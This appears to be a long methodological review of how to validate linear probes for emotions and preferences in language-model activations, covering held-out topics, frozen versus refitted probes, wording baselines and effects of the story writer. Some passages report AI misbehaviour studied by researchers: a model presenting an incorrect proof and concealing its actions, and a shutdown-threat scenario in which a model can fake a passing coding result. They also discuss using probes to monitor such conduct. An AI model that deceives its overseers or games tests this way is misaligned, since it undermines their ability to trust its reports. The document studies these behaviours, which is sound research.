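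Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on the story format. They derived a second set of directions from dialogues between a human and an AI, with a randomly assigned emotion for each. The two sets gave similar scores on messages that imply an emotion, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.66, though the agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". The results are therefore less likely to come from the story format, but they could still reflect the writer's habits, which only stories by other writers can test.

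### Twelve messages and a drug dose

The large collections contain many emotion words, so the researchers wrote 12 user messages, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. The message for "sad" is about a dog that died that morning. They measured the scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The score for the matching direction generally stood out. Matching messages to directions at random would get one of the 12 right on average.

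These messages are evidence against the explanation that the directions only respond to an emotion's name, but they are a weaker test of vocabulary in general. The "loving" message contains "grateful", which is another of the 171 emotion words, and the "guilty" one ends with "I feel terrible". Each emotion also has only one message, so it always appears with the same event. The "desperate" message combines long unemployment, exhausted savings and an eviction notice, which are close to the plots of the "desperate" stories.

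The scores at the colon may also reflect the coming reply more than the user. All 12 messages raised the "loving" score, which Sofroniew and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency to respond with empathy. In another experiment, the correlation with scores on the reply was 0.87 for scores at the colon and 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

The templates with numbers are a much better control. In one of them, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", only X changes. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "afraid" score increased and the "calm" score fell as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. The topic, style and other words can't explain this change because they stay the same. Drug overdoses also aren't among the 100 story topics, so this is a small test on a new topic.

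Word associations can't easily explain the result. If a text-only baseline averages the static word vectors of $n$ tokens, replacing the token "1" with "8" moves the average by

$$\frac{w_8-w_1}{n}$$

where $w_8$ and $w_1$ are the vectors for the two digits. This shift would be the same in any sentence of equal length, whether the number counted milligrams or birthday cards. To connect the number with danger, the model has to combine it with the drug and the unit.

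Sofroniew and colleagues traced where this happens by comparing doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg in a message from a user who feels great and wants more of the drug. At the digit, the early layers showed no clear difference between the doses. In later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, and the gap was greatest just before the reply. The words around the number are positive, so a probe that only detected frightening words would not produce this pattern.

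Negation gives similar evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages in which a user is feeling an emotion with messages in which the user is not feeling it. At the emotion word, the early layers gave similar positive scores in both versions, but by the late layers the score for the negated version had dropped to near zero. Keyword detection may therefore explain the scores in the early layers, but it doesn't explain those in the layers they take most of their results from.

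The researchers also looked for story content in the directions themselves. They added each of 12 directions to the model's activations while it answered "What just happened?" The replies didn't mention events from the stories, and mostly explained that the conversation had just begun. This makes it unlikely that the directions encode specific plots, such as the ring in the pawn shop, but they could still encode general circumstances. The five words that the "desperate" direction promotes most include "bankrupt", which describes a financial situation. That could be left over from stories about money trouble, or it could be a normal association, since bankrupt people are often desperate.

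### Shuffled labels and held-out topics

Neither the main text nor the appendix describes a shuffled-label test or a held-out-topic test of the story directions. The missing shuffled-label test is not a serious gap, because with 1,200 stories per emotion, the random error in each mean is about 35 times smaller than the scatter among individual stories ($\sqrt{1{,}200}\approx 35$). Directions made of noise would also not have responded sensibly to a drug dose.

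Hollowell did run a shuffle for one of the paper's geometric results. Using the 45 emotion words that have human ratings, Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the main axis of variation among Claude's 171 directions correlates with pleasantness at 0.81, and the second axis with arousal at 0.66. For Gemma, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Hollowell shuffled the labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle matched either value, so $p\approx 0.0002$.

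Chance therefore doesn't explain the match with human ratings, but vocabulary explains a good part of it. Hollowell repeated the analysis with Gemma's static token embeddings, averaged over the same stories without running any layer of the model. The correlation was 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal. The directions for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960 in these embeddings, compared with 0.987 in the later layer. Sofroniew and colleagues write that a simple embedding model would probably reveal similar structure, and they treat the geometry only as a sanity check.

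A held-out-topic test would be more informative than a shuffle. The researchers could compute the directions from 80 topics and classify the stories on the other 20. This would be a hard test for a probe trained on few topics, but these directions would probably pass it easily, because plots specific to one topic contribute so little to them. Plots that recur across topics would also help on the held-out topics. If angry characters smash things in stories on every topic, a direction that partly detects smashing will work on the held-out stories too.

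### Emotion or situation?

Sofroniew and colleagues examined where the directions activate within the training stories and found the highest scores where the text expresses the emotion or lets a reader infer it. They conclude that the directions mainly represent the emotion concept, but add that they are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". The pattern is evidence against the directions tracking a stylistic habit spread evenly through the text, but they could still be tracking plot cues, because readers infer desperation from details like a bounced rent check.

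The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris considers this caveat too mild. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) responds to Anthropic's use of the method on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Sofroniew and colleagues had admitted that their directions may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings". Peiris quotes this and replies that the problem would arise with any stimuli, as long as researchers extract directions by sorting texts into human emotion categories. On this view, the model may represent features of situations, such as how many options are left, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. Emotion directions would then pick up those features because people describe such situations in emotional language.

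The algebra supports Peiris on the extraction step. Suppose that the activations contain only situational features $s$, so that $h=Ws+\varepsilon$ for some matrix $W$, and nothing that represents emotion separately. The difference of means is then, apart from sampling error,

$$v_e=W(\bar s_e-\bar s)$$

where $\bar s_e$ is the average situation in the stories for emotion $e$. This is nonzero whenever the emotions come with different situations. "Afraid" and "terrified" would get similar directions because frightened and terrified characters face similar things. Balancing the topics doesn't help, since the situations differ within each topic, and more stories would only estimate the same mixture more precisely.

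Peiris's evidence from the model's behavior is less convincing. In one episode, Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" score rose during its attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion representation, because the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction normally depends on apparent success, and a mathematician can be satisfied with a proof that contains an undiscovered error, so both accounts predict the same scores here.

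The validation experiments don't settle the question, because most of them change the situation together with the emotion. A larger dose of Tylenol is more frightening because it is more dangerous, so a direction for danger would pass the test just as well as a direction for fear. The cheerful overdose message somewhat favors Peiris, because the "terrified" score rises with the dose already during the user's message, even though the user expresses happiness. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation, not the speaker's expressed emotion.

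Other results in the same paper are hard to explain if the directions track only situations. When users insulted Claude or called its work garbage, the "angry" direction did not activate on Claude's calm replies, although the situation was clearly provocative. In another experiment, the text stated that one person felt one emotion and another person felt a different one. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. The emotion came from a stated label, not from an eventful plot like those in the stories. A direction that mixes an emotion with its usual circumstances could produce all of these results.

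Peiris proposes running the emotion directions on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. Anthropic had analyzed these episodes with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found that features for concealment and manipulation were active. Peiris argues that if the emotion scores stayed flat, the structure that matters for safety would lie outside the emotion directions. This result would be important for monitoring a model through its emotion scores, but it would not show whether the "afraid" direction represents fear or danger, because even a perfect fear probe should stay flat during calm, calculated deception.

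Separating the two requires texts in which the events stay the same and only the reaction changes. The story design comes close, since it includes 12 calm and 12 desperate stories about a tenant who receives an eviction notice. However, the calm tenants may have savings or another apartment to go to, so a researcher would first need to rewrite the stories in pairs with identical circumstances. The researcher could then compute the "desperate" direction from the other 99 topics and score the 24 rewritten stories. The direction would be tracking the eviction if the calm versions scored as high as the desperate ones, and the tenant's reaction if they scored much lower.

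## Testing an emotion direction on other datasets and held-out topics

The checks on Claude's emotion vectors mostly used texts without emotion labels, so the researchers had to judge the top passages by reading them. Labeled datasets allow a more exact test, in which a researcher derives a direction from one dataset and scores it on another. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared a synthetic dataset with eight human-written ones. In their ICLR 2026 abstract, they conclude that language models have a "universal emotional subspace". The strength of their evidence for this depends on which parts of the analysis they kept fixed across datasets.

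Their synthetic dataset consists of neutral sentences reworded to express various emotions, which keeps much of the content fixed. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens, subtracted the overall mean and used singular value decomposition to find the principal components. The leading components form the emotion subspace, and they kept 50 for some comparisons.

The eight test datasets are Reddit comments, two collections of tweets (one of them in both English and Spanish), English news headlines, German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube and Facebook comments, and French texts for children. They cover six languages including English, not the five stated in the paper. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, plus Ministral 8B.

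### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the first dataset, while a refitted probe learns new weights from the labels of the second. Suppose that two emotions in the second dataset differ by three standard deviations along some direction, and that the texts scatter equally in all directions. If the frozen probe's weights point at an angle $\theta$ to that direction, its AUROC is

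$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{3\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With enough training texts, a refitted probe finds the right direction whatever the angle.

| Angle between the two directions | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 120° | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The refitted score shows only that a probe can decode the labels in the second dataset. A researcher needs the frozen score to learn whether the two datasets share a direction. Keeman reported frozen scores for transfer between keyword texts and vignettes, but the emotion subspace study combines frozen and refitted parts.

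| Part of the analysis | On each human-written dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion subspace | Frozen | |
| Mean activation for each emotion | Recomputed | Cosine similarity with the synthetic mean: 0.83–0.94 |
| Linear map onto the synthetic activations | Refitted | Mean squared error: 0.89–1.90 |
| Emotion classifier | Unclear | Accuracy: 39–47% |

The cosine similarities come closest to a frozen test, since they require no fitting beyond averaging. But they could be high because all texts share a large component of their activations. Suppose each emotion's mean activation is $m+a_e$, where $m$ is the same for all emotions in both datasets and is three times as long as the emotion-specific part $a_e$. Even if the emotion-specific parts from the two datasets are perpendicular to each other and to $m$, the cosine similarity is $9/(9+1)=0.9$. Subtracting a common mean first would remove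 this problem, but the paper describes that step only for the decomposition. The similarities would also be more informative alongside those for mismatched emotions, such as human-written anger and synthetic happiness.

The linear map is a refitted probe in disguise. Reichman and colleagues computed

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\lVert YW-X\rVert_F^2$$

where each row of $Y$ is the activation for a human-written text and the matching row of $X$ is the activation for a synthetic text with the same emotion label. Let $Z$ record the labels, with a 1 in the column for each text's emotion, and let $M$ contain the synthetic mean for each emotion. Then $X=ZM+E$, where $E$ is the scatter of the synthetic texts around their means. If the pairing within each emotion is random, $E$ is unrelated to $Y$ and contributes nothing on average, so

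$$W^*\approx(Y^\top Y)^{-1}Y^\top Z\,M=BM$$

The matrix $B$ holds the weights of a least-squares probe trained on the labels of the human-written dataset. The map therefore decodes the emotion with a refitted probe and then outputs the corresponding synthetic mean. Its error could be low even if the two datasets represented emotions along completely different directions, so a low error is not evidence that they share a direction.

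According to the methods section, the classifiers were trained on activations projected into the synthetic subspace and evaluated on human-written datasets, which could mean they were tested without refitting. But according to the datasets section, all probes used only human-written texts, which implies refitting. The conclusion refers to probes that generalize from one domain to another, but the paper has no table of results for each pair of training and test sets.

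The 39–47% accuracies seem to come from the full activation space, not the frozen subspace. They match the averages that the appendix labels "full-space", and the averages for the 50-dimensional subspace are lower, at 34–39%. If the researchers refitted the classifiers inside the subspace, the accuracies would still show that directions from synthetic texts retain emotional information about other texts. But a classifier refitted on the full activations would use nothing from the synthetic dataset.

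Accuracy also varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. In four of the five models, the classifiers scored 11% on both the English and the Spanish tweets in the EmoEvent dataset. In the fifth, the base Llama model, they scored 55% and 50% respectively. The paper's steering experiments distinguish nine emotions, and random guessing among nine would be right about 11% of the time. Such a uniform failure looks more like a mismatch in the labels than a property of the activations. Without these tweets, the average for the instruction-tuned Llama rises from 43% to 52%.

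Reichman and colleagues offer two arguments that the subspace represents emotion and not some other property of the texts. One is a contrast with GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They compared distances between activations in each dataset with the corresponding distances in the synthetic data, as a ratio that is ideally 1. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the average ratio was 29 for the math problems and between 0.52 and 1.04 for five of the nine emotional test sets. The other four had severe distortion in 40–71% of the model's layers. But math problems also differ from emotional texts in genre and vocabulary, so unemotional tweets would have been a fairer contrast.

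The other argument is that the subspace can't merely encode style, because style varies so much between the datasets. For example, sentences average 26 words in the synthetic texts and 6 in the headlines. But these differences don't rule out a style confound, which depends on how style varies with emotion within each dataset. If angry texts contain more exclamation marks than happy ones in every dataset, a direction for exclamation marks will transfer from long sentences to short ones.

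### Leaving out one topic at a time

Researchers with a single dataset can test transfer by training on some topics and testing on another. A study from May 2026 applied this method to preferences, not emotions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. From many such choices they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, using a model in which

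$$\Pr[\text{choose } i \text{ over } j]=\Phi(\mu_i-\mu_j)$$

They then trained a ridge regression on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of each task prompt. Such a probe could predict utilities by recognizing topics. Gemma strongly prefers math and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that detects only whether a task is math would predict many choices.

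To test for this, they had a language model sort the tasks into 14 topics. For each topic, they trained a probe on the other 13 and used it to predict the utilities of the tasks in the held-out topic. They then pooled the predictions from all 14 runs and correlated them with the measured utilities.

| Model | New tasks on familiar topics | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
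| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

The small drops suggest that the probes rely little on cues specific to the training topics. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of regression on text embeddings from a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The baseline did worse than the probes on familiar topics, and the gap widened on held-out topics, which suggests that the baseline depended more on topic.

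The size of such a gap depends on how good the baseline is. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum report from the same project, used 12 topics and a much smaller embedding model. On held-out topics, the correlation was 0.82 for the probe on Gemma and only 0.35 for the baseline. A commenter objected that the embedding model had just 22 million parameters. A baseline that small can understate how much the text itself reveals. Using an 8-billion-parameter model addresses the objection, but a model that large may itself represent how desirable a task is. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge this, and in one test of separating harmful from benign requests, the large baseline outperformed their probe.

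Pooling predictions across held-out topics can also produce a high correlation for a probe that can't rank the tasks within a topic. If half of the variance in utilities lies between topics, a probe that predicts exactly the topic's average utility for every task has a pooled correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$. Researchers who study emotions can avoid this problem by including every emotion in every topic and computing the AUROC separately within each held-out topic.

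A held-out topic about eviction is an easy test if the training set includes stories about unpaid rent, so it's better to hold out related topics together. Every step that uses the texts, including choosing the layer, must use only the training topics. As with reworded stories, the number of groups limits the precision. If the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.07 across 14 topics, the standard error of the average is about 0.02.

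Gilg and colleagues also refitted the utilities and the probe five times, leaving out a different one of the five source datasets each time. The new directions had cosine similarities of 0.705 to 0.959 with the original. This shows that no single dataset determines the direction. They didn't score the new probes on the omitted datasets, so the experiment doesn't test transfer.

Another of their experiments kept the topic fixed and changed what the model prefers. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic and ran Gemma on them with and without a prompt assigning it an evil persona. With the persona, the probe's score for harmful tasks minus its score for benign ones rose from −4.52 to +1.15. The text baseline's difference stayed negative, going from −3.23 to −1.01. A probe that detects only the topic could do well on held-out topics that resemble the training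 ones, but it couldn't produce this reversal. On Qwen the difference shrank without changing sign, so this test provides evidence for only one model.

### Shared wording also transfers

A frozen probe can succeed on a new dataset because both datasets use similar words. Angry tweets and angry Reddit comments probably contain many of the same insults. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) measured how far wording alone transfers. For each pair of datasets, Garg trained a classifier on the words and short character sequences of the first and applied it unchanged to the second. The resulting score is the transfer floor, which a frozen activation probe has to beat on the same pair.

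Garg applied this to published probes that classify statements as true or false from the activations of Llama 2. Chance is 50%.

| Training statements | Test statements | Transfer floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is larger or smaller | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
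| Locations of cities | The same with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, the probes are nearly perfect at judging translations, even though wording learned from numbers or cities is useless for that task. This is strong evidence that the probes use something beyond shared wording. Scores within the number datasets would have been far less informative, because the wording classifier reached 97–99% there.

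The last row shows how a cue can reverse. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements can learn to call a statement true when the first number is high, a rule that gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe on the 13B model was wrong almost as often, so it may well have relied on a similar cue.

Garg also expresses a probe's score as a share of the range above the floor:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

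The ceiling is the best score achievable with the full input. When it is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which gives $(0.97-0.49)/(1-0.49)=0.94$ for the first row. Garg doesn't use the formula when the floor is far below chance, as in the last two rows.

The floor set by wording classifiers can also stay high after a change of dataset. Researchers had trained probes to detect the age, gender or socioeconomic status of users played by language models. Garg trained wording classifiers on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat. The classifiers identified age correctly 88% of the time (chance was 25%), gender 76% (chance was 50%) and socioeconomic status 90% (chance was 33%). An activation probe that scored 88% for age on the same split would have transferred well, but its score would not have shown that it detected anything beyond wording.

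For emotions, Barenholtz's word-vector directions provide a similar baseline, with an AUROC of about 0.85 on new topics. An activation probe that scored 0.85 on the same split would add nothing beyond word associations, while one that scored 0.95 would close two thirds of the gap between 0.85 and 1. The emotion subspace study has no such baseline, so shared wording could explain its results even if its classifier had clearly been frozen.

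Its range of languages could have been very useful here. English and Hindi share few character sequences, so a wording classifier trained on the English rewrites should be near chance on the Hindi stories. A frozen activation probe that did much better couldn't be relying on spelling. It could still rely on emotion words, because a multilingual model may compute similar activations for "sad" and its Hindi translation. A classifier using multilingual word vectors would be a better baseline for testing that possibility.

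Any single baseline is provisional, since a better text classifier might score higher. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines. For emotions, the series could run from word counts to static word vectors to a large embedding model. A probe that beats the word counts but not the word vectors might only be detecting synonyms of words from the training set.

### A probe that recognized the condition

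*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 forum post, reports a much larger drop. Its probes predict cheating, not emotion, although the experiment steered the model with emotion directions. One researcher ran the experiment on one small model, Gemma-2-2B. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models. The result is still a useful example of how a random split can mislead.

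In each scenario, the model has failed a coding task seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again, but it can fake a success. The 17 conditions combine three ways of cheating with different steering settings, such as making the model more "calm". The researcher trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the model would then cheat.

| Split of the data | AUROC across layers 4–24 |
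|---|---|
| Random, in five folds | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three batches of runs held out | 0.71–0.82 |
| One of 17 conditions held out | 0.49–0.52 |

The model cheated in 0% of runs in one condition and in 56% in another. A probe can therefore do well on a random split by recognizing the condition. If $p_i$ is the cheating rate in condition $i$ and all conditions have equally many runs, a score that consists of nothing but the condition's cheating rate has an AUROC of

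$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j p_i(1-p_j)\,g_{ij}}{\sum_i p_i\,\sum_j(1-p_j)}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i>p_j$, ½ if the rates are equal and 0 otherwise. With the 17 rates in the post, this comes to about 0.75. Recognizing the condition can thus account for most of the probes' margin over chance. It's no help when the condition is absent from training, because the probe hasn't learned that condition's rate.

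The split doesn't force every probe down to chance. Probes for how the model framed the task, such as whether it rationalized the shortcut, scored 0.65 to 0.80 on held-out conditions at layer 20. However, a language model assigned the labels, and a second one mostly disagreed with it about framing. The researcher concludes that the activations before the reply don't encode the decision to cheat in a form that carries over between conditions. With so few conditions, it's safer to say that a linear probe trained on 16 of them didn't find such an encoding.

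If an emotion dataset is compiled from several forums and some are angrier than others, a probe can score well on a random split by recognizing the forum instead of the emotion. Holding out one forum at a time would reveal this.

### Why a frozen direction can score low

Low accuracy on new texts doesn't prove that a direction was confounded, because the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold. Suppose fear texts score +1 on average and other texts −1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe labels everything above 0 as fear. With equally many texts of each kind, its accuracy is 84%. If every score is 2 points higher in the new dataset, perhaps because the texts are longer, the probe labels nearly everything as fear and its accuracy drops to 58%. But the order of the scores is unchanged, so the AUROC is 0.92 in both datasets. Choosing a new threshold on a few labeled texts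 would restore the accuracy without changing the direction.

This is a reason to report AUROC, or a correlation as in the preference study, along with accuracy. AUROC has to be computed separately for each dataset because pooling datasets with different offsets would distort the ranking. The emotion subspace study reports only accuracy for its classifiers, so even if they were frozen, it would be unclear whether low accuracy came from the direction or from the thresholds between emotions.

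The two datasets may also use different labeling rules. One may record what the writer felt and the other what readers thought the writer felt. These labels often disagree, as they did in the crowd-enVENT corpus, so a perfect probe for the writer's emotion would do poorly on the readers' labels. The datasets may also separate similar emotions differently, so that some texts labeled "fear" in one would be labeled "anxiety" in the other.

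Refitting can't detect this problem, because a refitted probe learns the new dataset's labeling rules. It is better to have people relabel a sample of the new texts using the first dataset's rules, then score the frozen probe again on that sample. If the AUROC rises sharply, the original labels were at least part of the cause.

The new texts may also contain less information about emotion. Garg demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the simulated data changed, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe's score went from 78% to 82%, so the activations were as informative as before, relative to what the data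 allowed.

Nobody can calculate the exact maximum accuracy a probe could reach on emotions in tweets or headlines, but the accuracy of a refitted probe or of human readers gives a rough estimate. If both are low, a low score for the frozen probe is only weak evidence against its direction.

The following table shows what to expect if only one of these causes is present.

| Cause | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Refitted probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, AUROC after relabeling |
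|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Low | High | High | High |
| Different labeling rules | Low | Low | High | High |
| Less information in the texts | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Confounded direction | Low | Low | High | Low |

When refitting helps but relabeling doesn't, the most likely cause is a confounded direction. It may be unclear whether the original or the refitted direction is confounded. If a probe trained on stories fails on tweets and a probe refitted on tweets succeeds, the refitted probe may have learned a confound in the tweets. The researcher can test both probes, without retraining them, on a third dataset with the same topics for every emotion. A probe that scores well on tweets but near 0.5 on the third dataset probably relied on something specific to tweets.

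An AUROC far below 0.5 means the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round, which neither a shifted threshold nor a lack of information would cause. Unless the labels are reversed, the probe is probably relying on a cue whose link to the emotion has flipped, as happened with the number cue between "larger than" and "smaller than".

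## Changing who wrote the emotional stories

Testing on held-out topics doesn't control for the writer's style if one model wrote all the stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote every story used for Claude's emotion vectors, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote every story used for the directions in *Reading Between The Lines*. If such a model habitually depicts grief with coffee going cold, short sentences and a character staring out of a window, those habits would appear in grief stories on every topic, including the held-out ones. A direction that captured those habits would therefore still score well.

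### Habits that cancel and habits that remain

With balanced topics and many stories, the mean activation for writer $w$ and emotion $e$ is roughly

$$\bar h_{w,e}=m+a_e+s_w+g_{w,e}$$

Here $m$ is common to all stories, and $a_e$ comes from the emotion whoever the writer is. The term $s_w$ is the writer's constant style, such as a fondness for semicolons, and $g_{w,e}$ is whatever this writer does differently for this emotion. Subtracting the writer's mean over all emotions gives

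$$v_{w,e}=(a_e-\bar a)+(g_{w,e}-\bar g_w)$$

The writer's constant style doesn't affect the emotion directions, however distinctive it is. If 80% of the writer's stories contain semicolons whatever the emotion, semicolons contribute nothing to any direction. But if coffee goes cold in 60% of the grief stories and 5% of the others, that difference stays in the "grief" direction, and adding topics or stories won't remove it. Logistic regression has the same weakness. It can't use a feature that is equally common under every label, but it can use cold coffee to identify grief stories.

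A writer's constant style matters again once a dataset has several writers. It shifts all of that writer's scores by $s_w\cdot v_e$, so researchers should compute the AUROC separately for each writer. If the writers contribute different shares of each emotion, their styles also stay in the direction, as an unbalanced topic would. Zhang and Zhong's mix of human and machine-produced comments has this problem.

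### When the writer predicts the label

Language models differ enough in style for a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to identify which of five chat models wrote an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Shuffling the words barely lowered the accuracy, so much of the difference in style lies in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased the answers, so having one model reword everything is not a reliable way to remove the original model's style.

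These results show that a probe could easily learn who the writer is, though not that style varies with emotion. Whether knowing the writer helps the probe depends on the labels. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audits EmoPrefer, a benchmark where knowing the writer helps a great deal. In EmoPrefer, people watch a video, read two descriptions of the emotions in it and choose the more accurate one. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and every pair comes from two different systems. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy, and random guessing gets about 50.

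| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 552 pairs in which the usual loser won |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 18.8 |
| Names of the two systems only | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge that reads both descriptions | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge with 12 video frames and audio | 66.8 | 27.5 |

A logistic regression that used only system names did about as well as a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the descriptions. The names were predictive because some systems' descriptions won far more often than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names, the regression's score fell to 47.3.

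The trained judges didn't see the systems' names, but they could infer them from the text, since a simple word-frequency classifier identified the system 99.5% of the time. The last column covers the pairs in which people preferred the description from the system with the lower win rate. The judges did much worse than random guessing on these pairs, which suggests that they had learned to favor certain systems, just as the setting-only probe favors forests and fails when the settings are swapped.

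The labels in this audit are preferences, not emotions. A system may also win often because its descriptions are more accurate, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that people choose only by style. For emotion probes, the lesson is only that a model can score well by recognizing the writer if the share of each label varies by writer. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of systems. The equivalent for emotions is to have every writer produce equally many stories for each emotion. A writer's constant style then no longer predicts the emotion, although habits specific to an emotion still can.

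### Three story writers

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much emotion directions depend on the writer. They used three models that process both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. For each model, they derived directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven separate sources. Three are story sets, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL, with 1,200 stories per emotion. The other four are image sets: the face datasets AffectNet and RAF-DB, synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes. They followed the method used for Claude's vectors, including the step that removes variation found in neutral material.

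Models use their activation dimensions differently, so the same emotion can have perpendicular directions in two models. Xing and colleagues therefore used two measures that compare only how the six emotions relate to one another.

Linear CKA, short for centered kernel alignment, starts by subtracting the mean of the six vectors. It then takes the inner product of every two vectors, which gives a 6 × 6 table $K$ for one set of directions and $L$ for the other. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

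$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the cosine distance between the emotions in each of the 15 possible pairs and ranks the pairs from closest to furthest in each set. It then correlates the two rankings. If fear is closest to surprise in one set but to anger in the other, the correlation is lower.

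| What changes | Comparisons | CKA, median (range) | RSA, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, with the source fixed | 21 | 0.99 (0.94–1.00) | 0.95 |
| The source, with the model fixed | 63 | 0.90 (0.69–0.98) | 0.66 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the source affects the geometry more than the model does. Both measures support this, but a CKA of 0.90 is much less impressive than it looks. If someone shuffled the emotion names in one set, the average CKA would be

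$$\frac{1}{5\sqrt{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k\mu_k^2}}$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $\mu_k$ are the shares of variance along the five principal components of each set. With the shares that Xing and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL, this comes to between 0.72 and 0.80 for two story sets. Six random directions would do even better. In a space of 4,096 dimensions they are almost perpendicular to one another, and their CKA with the story directions would be about 0.85 to 0.94. The inner product of each vector with itself dominates the tables, and those entries are large in any set. RSA leaves them out, and its average under shuffled names is zero, so the drop from 0.95 to 0.66 is the more informative result.

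That drop doesn't measure the writer's influence, however, because only nine of the 63 comparisons are between two story sets. Another 18 are between two image sets, and 36 are between stories and images. Much of the disagreement comes from one face dataset, RAF-DB. The median RSA is 0.04 for comparisons that involve it and 0.75 for those that don't.

Xing and colleagues report the cosine similarity between matching directions within the same model only for stories. They also fitted a rotation that aligns five of the emotions across two story sets, then measured the similarity for the sixth.

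| Writers | Cosine similarity, same emotion | After a rotation fitted to the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen3-Max | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71–0.73 |
| Gemini and Qwen3-VL | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-VL | 0.67–0.69 | 0.70–0.72 |

The ranges cover the three models and are very narrow, so the similarity depends on who wrote the stories and hardly at all on which model reads them. All the values in the last column are more than four standard deviations above the values obtained with shuffled emotion names. For comparison, story directions and image directions have a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31.

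Changing the writer changed the directions more than switching between two related models did. InternVL3.5's language component is based on Qwen3, so its directions can be compared directly with Qwen3-VL's. On the same stories, the two models' directions had a similarity of 0.93 to 0.94.

A shortage of stories can't explain much of the difference between writers. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) made directions in a similar way for pairs of opposites such as compassion and cruelty. Directions from the two halves of a set with 1,000 stories per side had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994.

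What the figures mean for an emotion direction takes one more assumption. Suppose that the writer-specific parts of two directions are equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine similarity is then the shared part's portion of the squared length:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Similarities of 0.60 to 0.71 would mean that 29–40% of each direction's squared length is specific to the writer. A probe could still transfer well. Under the earlier simplified model, with emotions three standard deviations apart, a frozen probe with a similarity of 0.60 has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the new writer's stories.

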